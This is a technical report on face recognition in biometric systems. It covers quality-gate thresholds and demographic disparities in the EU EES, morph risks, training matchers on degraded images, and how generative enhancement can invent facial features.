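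Liang (2026) reported in *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* that airlines and airports proposed six changes to the EES in October, including wider pre-enrolment. If travellers could take their photos before reaching the queue, retakes would not delay anyone else, so the rejection threshold could be stricter. However, staff would have less control over lighting and who is in the photo.

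### Unequal rejection rates

A quality gate can reject one group's photos more often than another's even when every photo is equally useful to the matcher. A small difference in scores is enough. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, and that the average is 70 in group A and 65 in group B:

| Threshold | Group A rejected | Group B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
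| 45 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 reduces the gap in rejection rates from 4.4 percentage points to about half a point. People in group B are still several times as likely to have an image rejected, but this happens to far fewer of them.

Yang and colleagues looked for such differences in NIST's tests of quality software. The photos came from immigration applications, and staff took them with a dedicated device after asking people to remove their glasses, face the camera and keep a neutral expression. Yang and colleagues compared people born in East Africa, East Asia, Eastern Europe, South Asia, South East Asia and West Africa, and separated the results by sex. They used region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so they left out countries with high migration between continents, such as France and the United States.

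For each program, NIST plotted the distributions of six measures: open eyes, an open mouth, underexposure, overexposure, resolution and overall quality. With ideal software, the distributions would be the same for every group. The plots do not give a single rejection rate for each group because that rate depends on the operator's threshold, but an operator can use them to see which groups' images would fall below a threshold it is considering.

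NIST attributes any differences in this dataset to the software, because the capture conditions were so consistent. That reasoning is less convincing for exposure, because the same lamp and camera settings can produce a well-exposed photo of a light-skinned person and an underexposed photo of a darker-skinned person.

Grother explains that dark skin is difficult to photograph because it reflects little diffuse light but produces strong highlights. A camera may therefore make most of the face too dark and the shiny spots too bright. If the face is too dark for the matcher, the low score reflects a real problem, although the camera and lighting caused it.

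The score can also be wrong. A simple brightness measure cannot distinguish dark skin from poor exposure, so it may reject a photo that the matcher could have used. OFIQ's exposure measures vary between demographic groups, but Merkle said its checks for open eyes and a closed mouth showed no demographic bias, according to Biometric Update.

In 2016, New Zealand's online passport system rejected a photo of Richard Lee, a man of Asian descent, because it wrongly judged his eyes to be closed. In 2020, the BBC tested the UK's online passport photo checker on photos of more than 1,000 politicians. The checker rated photos as poor quality for 22% of dark-skinned women, 15% of dark-skinned men, 14% of light-skinned women and 9% of light-skinned men. These figures count the checker's warnings rather than failed matches, so they do not show how many photos were really unsuitable.

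The remedy depends on the cause. If the photos are really too dark, a retake under the same lamp will probably be dark too. The operator needs more diffuse light on the face and must set the exposure for the face rather than the background. Grother also suggests sensors that record more levels of brightness, and asks phone makers to offer a capture mode designed for biometrics.

If the matcher can use the rejected photos, the operator should relax or replace the quality check. A trial can test this by running the matcher on all the photos, including those the check would reject, and calculating the rejection rate and false non-match rate (FNMR) for each group. If one group has a higher rejection rate but no higher FNMR, the quality check is the likely cause. In the meantime, sending doubtful photos to a trained reviewer can limit the harm, provided the reviewer can override the software.

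### Monitoring and recalibration

Quality scores can reveal problems with a site as well as with individual photos. NIST notes that quality statistics over a large collection can show differences by time of day, season and collection site. For example, if rejections rise at one desk every afternoon, low sunlight may be shining into the camera. If quality declines over several months, the cause might be a dirty lens.

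Some variation is due to chance. A site that takes 2,000 photos a day and normally rejects 5% of them should expect about 100 rejections a day, and between 80 and 120 on most days. In a single hour with 100 photos, it should expect about five, but anything from one to nine would be normal. To find a time-of-day problem, the operator should combine counts from the same hour over several weeks.

The operator also needs to monitor matching errors, because scores alone cannot show whether the gate is improving recognition. The EES rules require eu-LISA to measure biometric accuracy at least once a month, using samples of the data that member states capture. The system estimates the FMR by comparing travellers' images with randomly chosen records of other people. It estimates the FNMR by counting failed comparisons with travellers' own records when another check has confirmed their identity. The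 Commission acknowledges that these supposedly genuine travellers could still include an undetected impostor.

A new camera usually changes the distribution of scores. It may produce less noise and raise nearly everyone's score by ten points. With the old threshold, the gate may then reject almost nobody. Running both cameras side by side for a trial period shows how the scores have changed and whether photos with a given score still fail as often.

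A new matcher changes which photos fail but not their quality scores, unless it also produces those scores. Suppose a better matcher reduces the failures in the 10–19 band of the earlier table from 20 to 5. Catching each failure would then take 30 retakes instead of 7.5. If a failure is as bad as 12 retakes, photos in this band would no longer be worth rejecting. An operator that kept rejecting 5% of photos would lose much of the time that the better matcher could save.

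An update to the quality software needs a new trial too, even if the scale still runs from 0 to 100. Before the EES went live, eu-LISA planned to fine-tune its quality threshold after measuring the system's accuracy.

### High scores on manipulated photos

A high quality score does not show that a photo is authentic. A face morph, for example, blends photos of two people into one image that may match both of them. If a criminal's accomplice obtains a genuine passport with a morph of the two of them as its photo, the criminal may be able to travel on it.

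Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *StableMorph*, used a diffusion model to create morphs from two research collections, FRLL and FRGC. They scored the results with OFIQ and compared them with genuine photos and with morphs from older methods:

| Images | Average quality, FRLL | Average quality, FRGC |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photos | 56.6 | 61.9 |
| FaceMorpher (blends facial landmarks) | 61.0 | 58.5 |
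| MIPGAN-II (older image generator) | 44.4 | 47.3 |
| StableMorph | 85.4 | 85.4 |

The StableMorph images scored well above the genuine photos on average. A quality check might reject some MIPGAN-II morphs because they look washed out or grainy, but raising its threshold would remove more genuine photos than StableMorph images. The StableMorph images could also fool research matchers about as well as the older morphs did, though slightly less well on FRLL.

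This is not a malfunction of OFIQ, because a clear morph may match very well, which is why it is dangerous. Detecting a morph requires a separate test that either looks for signs of manipulation in the image or compares the image with a trusted photo of the person.

Taking a live photo under supervision prevents an applicant from submitting a prepared file. The EES normally does this, but when it falls back on the image in the passport chip, it could import a morph already stored there. Replacing that image with a live photo would remove the morph from the EES record, but the biometric check required before the replacement would not necessarily expose the fraud, because either person in the morph might pass it.

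## Training the matcher on degraded images

Better training lets a matcher handle more of the difficult images that a quality gate would otherwise reject. Most large training sets consist of fairly good web photos and contain few tiny or blurred faces. Surveillance images of people whose identity is known are scarce and expensive to collect, so developers artificially degrade good photos and keep the correct name on each degraded copy.

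### A degradation pipeline, step by step

At the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, adapted a pipeline called Real-ESRGAN, which came from research on enlarging images. It starts with an aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels and chooses new random settings for every image:

| Step | What the software does | How often |
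|---|---|---|
| Blur | smears the image with a random filter, either evenly or more in one direction | always |
| Resizing | scales it by a factor of 0.15 to 1.5, to between 17 and 168 pixels wide | always |
| Noise | adds random speckle | always |
| Compression | saves it as a JPEG and reopens it | always |
| Second round | repeats the blur, resizing and noise | 80% of images |
| Final size | resizes it to 32 by 32 pixels, with optional halos around edges and another JPEG save | always |

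The order of the degradations roughly follows what happens in a camera. The lens blurs the scene, the sensor divides it into pixels and adds noise, and the software compresses the result. The second round imitates someone resizing the picture and saving it again.

Many developers use lighter degradation that leaves a large share of the training photos unchanged. In *AdaFace*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) used three operations, each with a probability of 20%: blacking out everything outside a random rectangle, shrinking and re-enlarging the image, and changing its colour and brightness. If the draws are independent, 49% (1 − 0.8³) of images undergo at least one operation and fewer than 1% undergo all three.

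For FunFace, Babnik and colleagues added four operations to the training augmentations, bringing the total to seven. Each image has a 20% chance of receiving added noise, a 20% chance of having a rectangle masked out, a 20% chance of being slightly rotated or shifted, and a 5% chance of being converted to greyscale. With all seven operations in use, about 75% of images undergo at least one.

### When the damage goes too far

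If a pipeline shrinks a face to 7 pixels and enlarges it again, nobody can tell whose face it is, but training still pushes the network to name the right person. Kim and colleagues argue that the network will then reduce its training error by using other clues, such as clothing colour or image resolution. Those clues do not help it recognise the person in another photo.

Ordinary training corrects the network most for the images it gets wrong. The correction for each image is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the right person. An unrecognisable image's P stays near 0, so every time the image comes up, it produces a correction about ten times as large as that from an easy image with a P of 0.9.

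### AdaFace's margin

AdaFace reduces this problem by changing how training treats hard images based on the length of their embeddings. Poor images tend to have shorter embeddings.

During training, the network compares each embedding with a class centre for every person in the training set. Let θ be the angle between the embedding and the right person's centre. A margin *m* makes the task harder than it needs to be, so that the network learns to separate people more clearly. Two common training methods apply it in different ways:

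- CosFace replaces cos θ with cos θ − m.
- ArcFace replaces cos θ with cos(θ + m).

AdaFace moves between these forms. It first converts the embedding's length to a number *n*:

n = (length − average length) / (3 × standard deviation), limited to the range from −1 to 1

It then replaces cos θ with:

cos(θ − m × n) − m × (1 + n)

Kim and colleagues set *m* at 0.4, or about 23 degrees when it is used as an angle. The formula becomes ArcFace's when an embedding is very short (*n* = −1) and CosFace's when it is of average length (*n* = 0). The software treats *n* as a constant when it calculates corrections to the network, so training cannot make the task easier by shortening the embeddings.

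The margin also changes how strongly each image influences training. The weight 1 − P is multiplied by:

sin(θ − m × n) / sin θ

With a margin of 0.4, this factor is:

| Angle to the right person's centre | Short embedding (n = −1) | Average embedding (n = 0) | Long embedding (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 120° | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

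For short embeddings, the factor falls as the image gets harder, so training puts less emphasis on faces that may be unrecognisable. For long embeddings it rises, because the network can probably learn from a clear photo that it gets wrong. AdaFace reduces the emphasis gradually and never discards an image completely.

Kim and colleagues tested how augmentation affects AdaFace and CurricularFace, which gives harder images more weight as training proceeds. The high-quality figure is the average accuracy on five sets of fairly good photos. The low-quality figure is an average of search results on IJB-S, which contains 350 surveillance videos of 202 people.

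| Probability of each augmentation | CurricularFace, high quality | CurricularFace, low quality | AdaFace, high quality | AdaFace, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.85% | 41.00% | 96.72% | 40.95% |
| 20% | 96.75% | 40.84% | 96.88% | 41.82% |
| 30% | 96.59% | 40.58% | 96.78% | 41.93% |

Augmentation made CurricularFace slightly worse on both good and poor images. It improved AdaFace by about one percentage point on poor images without making it worse on good ones. The two methods performed almost equally without augmentation, so AdaFace's advantage in this test came from making better use of the degraded training images.

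The choice of training photos can matter more than the margin. The next table compares ArcFace and AdaFace on two training sets. TinyFace contains real low-resolution faces averaging 20 by 16 pixels. In the IJB-S test, the software searched for people in surveillance video using one good reference photo of each person. Both columns show the share of searches in which the right person ranked first.

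| Method and training set | Average of five high-quality sets | TinyFace | IJB-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, MS1MV2 | 96.78% | not reported | 57.35% |
| AdaFace, MS1MV2 | 97.19% | 68.21% | 65.26% |
| ArcFace, WebFace4M | 97.46% | 71.11% | 69.26% |
| AdaFace, WebFace4M | 97.51% | 72.02% | 70.42% |

AdaFace beat ArcFace by nearly eight points on IJB-S when both were trained on the older MS1MV2 dataset, but by only about one point when both were trained on WebFace4M. Switching from MS1MV2 to WebFace4M improved ArcFace by nearly 12 points. WebFace4M has fewer images than MS1MV2 (4.2 million against 5.8 million) but more than twice as many people.

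AdaFace also depends on embedding length being a good guide to quality, which Belabbaci and colleagues dispute, as described earlier. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, found a correlation of only 0.10 between length and SER-FIQ quality scores on 1,000 photos. Their alternative measure, based on how close an embedding is to the nearest class centres, had a correlation of about 0.5. Although this measure tracked quality better, a matcher they trained from scratch with it scored 55.3% on TinyFace, while one trained with AdaFace scored 60.0%.

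### How much artificial damage helps

To measure the effect of artificial damage, researchers have to change only the training images. Luevano and colleagues did this with EdgeFace-S, a network small enough for phones and cameras. They trained one version on normal photos and others on the same photos shrunk to 56, 28 or 14 pixels and enlarged again.

They tested each version on good photos they had shrunk, on TinyFace, and on the full-size photos in AgeDB-30. The TinyFace figures are mean average precision, which is high when the search ranks all of a person's images near the top. The table shows these figures for two alignment methods, a newer neural network called DFA and older padded crops.

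| Training images | Artificially shrunken photos (accuracy) | TinyFace, DFA | TinyFace, padded crops | AgeDB-30 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.85% | 52.55% | 47.24% | 94.38% |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.25% | 54.68% | 49.31% | 95.63% |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.74% | 49.31% | 48.51% | 95.67% |
| Shrunk to 14 pixels | 79.67% | not reported | 45.67% | 93.90% |

Training on mildly degraded images improved results on every test, including the one with good photos. With DFA alignment, the share of TinyFace searches that ranked the right person first rose from 59.66% to 61.40%. This version used CosFace's fixed margin, so augmentation can help without an adaptive margin. More severe degradation, which shrank images to 14 pixels, made the network worse on both TinyFace and AgeDB-30.

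The 28-pixel version would have looked best to a developer who tested only on artificially shrunken photos. On real small faces with DFA alignment, it did worse than the network trained on normal photos. With padded crops it did slightly better than that network, so how misleading the artificial test is depends on the alignment method. The 56-pixel version had the highest mean average precision with both methods.

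FunFace provides a second comparison, with a much larger network and AdaFace's margin. When Babnik and colleagues trained this network without augmentation, it ranked the right person first in 71.03% of TinyFace searches. With all seven operations, it did so in 72.99%. Accuracy on LFW, a set of fairly good press photos, rose from 99.80% to 99.85%, and accuracy on AgeDB fell from 98.07% to 97.93%. FunFace's new margin raised the TinyFace figure only slightly further, to 73.31%. The published AdaFace model, which used three operations, had scored 72.02%, so most of FunFace's advantage over it seems to come from the extra augmentation.

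In both studies, augmentation raised the TinyFace figure by about two percentage points. A bigger network helped far more in Luevano and colleagues' tests. EdgeFace-base, which had also been trained on about three times as many photos, ranked the right person first in 71.08% of searches without special training for small faces.

### Why artificial damage differs from real footage

Shrinking a photo with a formula affects the whole face in the same way, but in real footage several kinds of damage interact and vary across the image. A moving head blurs more than the background, a dark cheek is noisier than a bright forehead, and video compression may preserve one eye better than the other. Over long distances, air turbulence blurs and shifts parts of the face by different amounts, and the pattern changes from frame to frame.

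When good photos are degraded artificially, the faces are also correctly aligned first. In real footage, the software has to find the eyes and mouth in an image that is already poor. Luevano and colleagues attribute the gap between their artificial and real tests mainly to the type of degradation, because all the versions in each comparison used the same alignment. They add that alignment greatly affects absolute accuracy.

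A more realistic pipeline did not clearly solve the problem. The version of EdgeFace-S trained with the six-step pipeline reached a mean average precision of 53.74% on TinyFace, better than after normal training but below the 56-pixel version. It did very badly on good photos, scoring 93.48% on LFW and 75.21% on AgeDB-30, compared with 99.45% and 94.38% after normal training. The test shows the danger of training a matcher only on tiny faces and then using it for passport photos. It does not show that realistic damage is worse than simple shrinking, because this version was trained only on 32-pixel images and had a different input layer.

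*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with security-camera images. Training on artificially degraded high-resolution photos gave the best recognition accuracy of the training methods tested, but the models still could not handle the more complicated damage in real footage.

### Learning from a clean copy

In teacher-student training, also called distillation, a network that has learned from good photos guides one that sees damaged copies. In the version that Luevano and colleagues tested:

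1. The teacher computes an embedding from the clean photo. Its weights do not change.
2. The student computes an embedding from a damaged copy of the same photo.
3. Training reduces the distance between the two embeddings, while the student also learns to name the right person.
4. A further term keeps the student's class centres close to the teacher's.

In simplified form, with *a* and *b* as adjustable weights:

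loss = recognition loss + a × (distance between embeddings)² + b × (distance between class centres)²

This method gives the student a precise target even when the damaged copy contains little information about identity. The student's embeddings also stay comparable with those of good reference photos, which helps when an agency compares surveillance images with mugshots.

Distillation gave the largest gains on artificially damaged photos. At 28 pixels, the student network was 82.19% accurate, compared with 80.74% for the same network trained without a teacher and 78.85% for one trained on normal photos. On TinyFace with padded crops, however, the student's mean average precision was 47.94%, below the 48.51% of the network trained without a teacher. The student was also less accurate on good photos, at 93.10% on AgeDB-30 compared with 95.67% for the network trained without a teacher.

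The 56-pixel student did much better on good photos, reaching 95.72% on AgeDB-30, but it too was slightly behind the network without a teacher on TinyFace. The researchers suggest that copying the teacher helps when the test images are artificially and mildly degraded, but hurts when real images differ from those in training.

### Training for alignment errors

A matcher can also learn to tolerate faces that the alignment step has put slightly out of place. In *ARoFace*, Ebrahimi Saadabadi, Rahimi Malakshan and colleagues (2024) simulated such errors by making small random changes to the scale, rotation and position of test faces. Accuracy dropped sharply on poor images but hardly changed on good ones.

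Their training method looks for the small misalignments that cause the matcher the most trouble:

1. The software picks a random scale, rotation and shift for each training face.
2. It calculates how to change these values to increase the matcher's error, and adjusts them accordingly.
3. A limit on how far the eyes, nose and mouth corners can move keeps the face usable.
4. The matcher trains on both the aligned face and the misaligned copy.

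The next table shows the share of same-person comparisons that the matcher accepted on IJB-C at an FMR of one in 10,000:

| Matcher | Normal alignment | Disturbed alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.81% | 68.89% |
| ArcFace with ARoFace | 96.87% | 84.50% |
| AdaFace | 97.09% | 19.12% |
| AdaFace with ARoFace | 97.12% | 64.52% |

AdaFace is so sensitive to alignment that changing the face detector could cause more errors even if the matcher stayed the same. Operators may not expect this, because the ordinary IJB-C test does not reveal the sensitivity.

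ARoFace also improved searches on images that had not been deliberately altered. With ArcFace and WebFace4M, the share of TinyFace searches that ranked the right person first rose from 71.11% to 73.80%, but the share of same-person comparisons accepted on IJB-C fell slightly, from 97.16% to 96.87%. With AdaFace and a larger training set, the share of IJB-S searches from one surveillance video to another that ranked the right person first rose from 36.71% to 40.51%.

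In a smaller experiment, changes of scale alone raised the TinyFace result from 54.47% to 59.70%, and all three kinds of change together raised it to 65.26%. The gain was larger than in the tests with better training sets, where there was less room for improvement.

In these tests, random misalignments also improved accuracy on TinyFace but greatly reduced it on IJB-B and IJB-C. Yet FunFace's training included random rotations and shifts on 20% of images, and its augmentations did not reduce accuracy on IJB-C. The harm may therefore depend on the number of misaligned images, the size of the misalignments, or the matcher's margin.

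### Adding real low-quality images

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, compared ordinary augmentation with real low-quality training data. The real training data and the test footage both came from BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme that recorded people from long distances, high viewpoints and drones. The test footage covers 424 people to be found and 675 others who make the search harder.

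The researchers trained a vision transformer in three ways:

- **Ordinary augmentation:** WebFace4M photos with cropping, resizing, and colour and contrast changes.
- **Real data added:** the same, plus low-quality images from BRIAR.
- **Real and enhanced data added:** the same again, with enhancement applied to some of the BRIAR images as a further kind of augmentation.

They tested each model on the original footage and again after enhancing it. The table shows three measures: how often the right person was among the top 20 candidates, the share of same-person comparisons accepted at an FMR of 0.1%, and the share of enrolled people found in a search with a strict limit on errors. (The paper gives that limit as a false negative rate of 1%, but evidently means a false positive rate.)

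| Training | Test footage | Right person in top 20 | Same-person pairs accepted | Enrolled people found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | original | 65.09% | 28.99% | 16.70% | 36.93% |
| Ordinary augmentation | enhanced | 67.23% | 31.13% | 18.08% | 38.81% |
| Real data added | original | 73.90% | 32.58% | 17.70% | 41.39% |
| Real data added | enhanced | 74.53% | 32.83% | 17.88% | 41.75% |
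| Real and enhanced data added | original | 73.21% | 35.22% | 19.16% | 42.53% |
| Real and enhanced data added | enhanced | 73.58% | 35.53% | 19.30% | 42.80% |

Adding real poor-quality images to the training data raised the top-20 result by 8.81 percentage points. Enhancing the test footage added only 2.14 points for the model trained without those images and 0.63 points for the model trained with them. A later section covers the paper's test of enhancing only selected videos.

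Real data helped much less on the strictest measure, raising the share of enrolled people found from 16.70% to 17.70%. This matters for an automated watchlist, which cannot rely on a person to look through 20 candidates. Using enhanced images in training improved this measure and the share of same-person pairs accepted, but slightly lowered the top-20 result.

The experiment does not compare real data with a full degradation pipeline. The first model's training included resizing but no deliberate blur, noise or compression, and adding these might have provided part of the same gain. Tests by Luevano and colleagues and by Babnik and colleagues isolate the effect of artificial augmentation, but they use different images and measures, so their gains of about two points are not directly comparable with the 8.81 points here.

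The added images also came from the same programme as the test footage, so the model may have learned the look of BRIAR's cameras and locations as well as how to handle poor images in general. An operator with other cameras might gain less. The researchers did not report how the three models performed on good photos, so the added images could have reduced accuracy on those.

### Small adapters controlled by image quality

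Training a matcher further on poor images can make it less accurate on good ones. Dilaver and Riggan showed this with a vision transformer trained on WebFace4M. Retraining all 116 million of its weights on TinyFace raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 74.80% to just 75.10%. On CFP-FP, a test that pairs frontal and profile photos, the retrained model's accuracy was only 94.33%.

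Their alternative was to freeze the original network and add small trainable modules called adapters, with about 200,000 weights in total. Each adapter compresses the network's description of every image patch, combines information across patches, and expands the result into a correction. With adapters, the TinyFace figure was 75.99%, and accuracy on CFP-FP was 98.77%.

They then used an image quality score *q* between 0 and 1 to control the strength of the correction:

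output = original output + 0.75 × (1 − q) × correction

The software adds 7.5% of the correction for a good image with a *q* of 0.9 and 60% for a poor image with a *q* of 0.2. In one version of the system, adjusting the correction this way raised accuracy from 98.68% to 99.07% on CFP-FP and from 96.13% to 97.16% on AgeDB.

However, Dilaver and Riggan switched the control off and applied the full correction for TinyFace and SurvFace, a collection of real surveillance faces, because nearly all the images had low scores. An operator with images of mixed quality would need to keep the control on, and the tests do not show how well that works on the poorest images. The quality score also comes from Q-Align, a program that rates general picture quality, so it may not reflect how useful a face image is to a matcher.

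The gain of 1.19 points on TinyFace is small, equal to about 44 more correct results in 3,728 searches. Several existing types of adapter reached 75.8% to 75.9%, only a few correct results fewer. On SurvFace, the adapter raised the share of enrolled people found from 10.71% to 14.21%, at a false positive identification rate of 30%. Few operators would accept that many false alarms, and even at that rate the adapter missed about six in seven enrolled people.

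*FaceMoE* (2026) varies the processing by sending each image to different specialised parts of the network. Mild blur and JPEG compression barely changed its accuracy, but severe blur reduced it substantially, because too little identity information remained for any part of the network to use.

### What a buyer can do

Most operators buy a finished matcher and cannot retrain it, but they can find out how it handles poor images before signing a contract.

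A matcher with good overall accuracy can still do much worse on poor images, so buyers should ask vendors for the FNMR on good photos and on several ranges of face size and blur, all at the same threshold and with the FMR for each group. Vendors should also say whether the test images were real or artificially damaged, and whether they came from the same cameras as the training data, because a good result on shrunken passport photos is weak evidence of accuracy on security-camera footage.

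Operators should test a matcher on their own images, using real probes and references of people whose identity is certain. The test should cover the complete system, including face detection and alignment, and images in which the software finds no face should count as failures. Operators comparing two matchers should run both on the same image pairs.

Suppose that, at the same FMR, the current matcher fails on 200 of 1,000 same-person pairs and a new one fails on 170. If the new matcher fixes 50 of the old failures and causes 20 new ones, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It also helps to check the 20 new failures, because if most of them involve good photos, the new matcher may have improved on poor images but become worse on good ones.

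Training on degraded images changes the similarity scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the same false match rate (FMR), and the operator should reset it. If a trial has one probe and one reference for each of 1,000 people, comparing every probe with everyone else's references gives 999,000 scores between different people. For an FMR of 0.1%, the operator sets the threshold at the 999th highest of these scores. The operator should then check the FMR separately for poor images.

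Luevano and colleagues' tests show why a threshold from someone else's data is risky. They set each model's threshold to give an FMR of 1% on IJB-C, then applied it to another collection, which sorts people into four groups. These are the results on full-resolution photos:

| Training images | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.74% | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.37% |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 1.10% | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.60% |
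| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 1.37% | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.80% |

After training on shrunken images, the false match rate (FMR) rose for three of the groups and fell for the fourth, although the 56-pixel version was more accurate on most standard tests. The average doesn't show these differences, so operators should measure the FMR for each group they serve and set a threshold that keeps it acceptable for all of them.

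When the researchers reduced the test photos to 14 pixels, every model wrongly rejected more than 90% of same-person pairs at its threshold. If a trial gives similar results for the smallest faces, the operator should set a minimum face size for automatic matching.

Embeddings from the old and new matchers are generally not comparable, so changing the matcher usually means processing every stored reference photo again. An agency that kept only the embeddings and deleted the photos will have to enrol people again before it can benefit from better training.

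## How image enhancement works and how it can change a face

An operator who has no better photo or matcher can use software to enhance the image before comparing it. Some enhancement methods only adjust the brightness values that the camera recorded. Others generate eyes, skin and teeth that the camera didn't capture, and can turn a blurry picture of one person into a sharp picture of someone else.

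### From adjusting pixels to inventing them

The table starts with the methods that invent least.

| Method | Where the detail comes from | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast correction | the recorded pixels | stronger noise |
| Interpolation | averages of neighbouring pixels | a larger but still blurry face |
| Deblurring | the recorded pixels and an estimate of the blur | halos, stronger noise |
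| Multi-frame fusion | several recorded frames | ghosting when the face moves |
| Learned super-resolution | the recorded pixels and patterns from training photos | features that look too typical |
| Generative restoration | a face generator, guided by the recorded pixels | realistic features that the person does not have |
| Filling in hidden parts | a face generator, guided only by the visible surroundings | an entirely invented eye or mouth |

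Contrast correction stretches the range of brightness in an image. If a dim face uses only levels 20 to 71 on a scale of 0 to 255, subtracting 20 and multiplying by 5 spreads those levels over the full scale. This also makes the noise five times as strong. Stretching can't bring back detail in areas the sensor recorded as pure white, because all the pixels there have the same value.

Interpolation calculates new pixels between the recorded ones. For example, linear interpolation gives a value of 110 to a new pixel a quarter of the way from a pixel with a value of 100 to one of 140.

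Deblurring is meant to reverse blur caused by the lens or by movement. If blur reduced the contrast of fine detail to 5% of the original, the software has to multiply that contrast by 20, which also multiplies the noise at that scale by 20. This method cannot recover detail that the blur removed completely.

Multi-frame fusion combines frames of the same face from a video. Averaging *n* well-aligned frames divides random noise by √n, so 16 frames reduce it to a quarter. Small movements between frames also place the pixel grid at slightly different points on the face, which gives the software real extra detail. But averaging does not remove compression faults that appear in every frame, and the result is worthless if the software has combined frames of two different people.

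### Why one small image fits many faces

Suppose software enlarges a colour image from 16 by 16 pixels to 112 by 112, the input size of many matchers. With three colour values per pixel, it must produce 37,632 values from 768, or 49 for each input value. If the small image was made by averaging blocks of seven by seven pixels, each input value determines only the average of its 49 output values. The software can set 48 of them freely and adjust the last one to get the right average.

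Photos of different people can shrink to exactly the same small image. *PULSE* (2020) describes a method that searches the faces an image generator can produce for one that matches the small image when shrunk. A match does not show that the face is the right one, because many other faces would also match.

Learned super-resolution is trained on sharp photos and damaged copies of them, and it uses patterns from that data to select among the possible faces. If training penalises squared pixel error, the network's error is lowest when it outputs an average of the plausible faces.

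Suppose a cheek in a blurry photo is equally likely to have a mole (1) or not (0). An output of 0.5, a faint smudge, always has a squared error of 0.25. Choosing 0 or 1 at random gives a more realistic cheek but doubles the average squared error to 0.5, because half the choices are wrong and each wrong one has an error of 1. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) derives a general version of this trade-off for generative restoration, in which higher visual quality comes with more hallucination, or invented detail.

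Learned expectations can also be wrong for a particular person. Guo and colleagues list smooth skin, facial symmetry and typical positions of the features among these expectations. Enhancement software might therefore straighten a crooked nose or erase a scar, details that distinguish the person from others.

### Generative restoration

GFP-GAN, introduced in *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (2021), builds on a network already trained to generate realistic faces. It uses features from the damaged photo to adjust that network's internal signals at each position in the image. GFP-GAN restores a photo in one pass, whereas methods like PULSE need a new search for every photo.

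CodeFormer, which Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Blind Face Restoration with Codebook Lookup Transformer*, introduced, assembles a face from a fixed set of learned patterns called a codebook:

1. In training, an encoder reduces sharp photos of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The software replaces each cell with the most similar of 1,024 codebook entries, and a decoder learns to rebuild the photo from them.
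2. The developers then freeze the codebook and the decoder. A transformer learns to predict, from a damaged photo, which entries the sharp version would have used. It considers all the cells together, because the texture within a single damaged cell is a poor guide to the right entry.
3. For a new photo, the decoder draws a face from the predicted entries.

Choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the choices for all 256 cells take 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes. The finished picture takes 786,432 bytes before compression. The rest of its detail comes from what the decoder learned from other people's faces. A wrong entry may therefore produce a clear facial feature that doesn't match the person's real one, with no visible damage for the operator to notice.

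CodeFormer can also let more of the damaged photo through to the decoder. A weight *w* between 0 and 1 controls how much:

adjusted signal = signal + w × (α × signal + β)

The software calculates α and β from the damaged photo's features and the decoder's own signals. If a signal is 10, α is 0.2 and β is −4, the full correction is 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2. The adjusted signal is 10 with a weight of 0, 9 with the default weight of 0.5, and 8 with a weight of 1.

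A high weight keeps the result closer to the input, which helps if the damage is mild. If the damage is heavy, a high weight also carries over blur and artefacts, so the developers recommend a low one. An operator who adjusts the weight until the face looks good may be reducing the influence of the input image, which is the only evidence about the person.

Diffusion models can also restore faces, starting from random noise and using the damaged photo as a guide. Different starting noise can produce different faces from the same photo. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) says this randomness limits the models' reliability where identity matters, and proposes a more constrained method. Using the same starting noise each time makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. It is worse to try several starting points or weights and keep the result with the highest similarity score, because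 this gives the wrong person more chances to match.

Newer methods still invent details when the input is bad enough. *HDRFace* (2026) reports shifted eye shapes, imperfect beards and hallucinated teeth alignment in difficult cases. Its software first makes an intermediate restoration, and mistakes there can carry over into the final picture. In video, errors can also vary from frame to frame. *Show and Polish* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity drift", in which a restored face gradually stops looking like the same person. In one of its examples, CodeFormer lost a person's light blue irises.

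Filling in hidden parts involves the most guesswork. A photo of someone in dark glasses may show the width of the face and the position of the nose, but it contains almost nothing about the eyes. CodeFormer can fill in missing regions, and other restoration software may do so as a side effect. In *LAFR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that their diffusion-based method could draw skin over a hand or microphone in front of the face. It also turned some profile views too far towards the front, and produced a generic face when blur and compression were very heavy. A quality check on the enhanced picture might then classify the face as uncovered and frontal, even though it was partly covered and turned to the side in the original.

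### What processing can add, and what it cannot

An information-theory result called the data processing inequality sets a limit on all methods that work from a single image. Let *y* be the person's identity, *x* the recorded image and *z* the enhanced one. If the software calculates *z* from *x* alone, then:

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The enhanced image cannot contain more information about who the person is than the recorded image did. If photos of two people shrink to the same small image, any enhancer must treat both the same way, and no matcher can then tell them apart. Random noise in a diffusion model does not help, because it is independent of who the person is.

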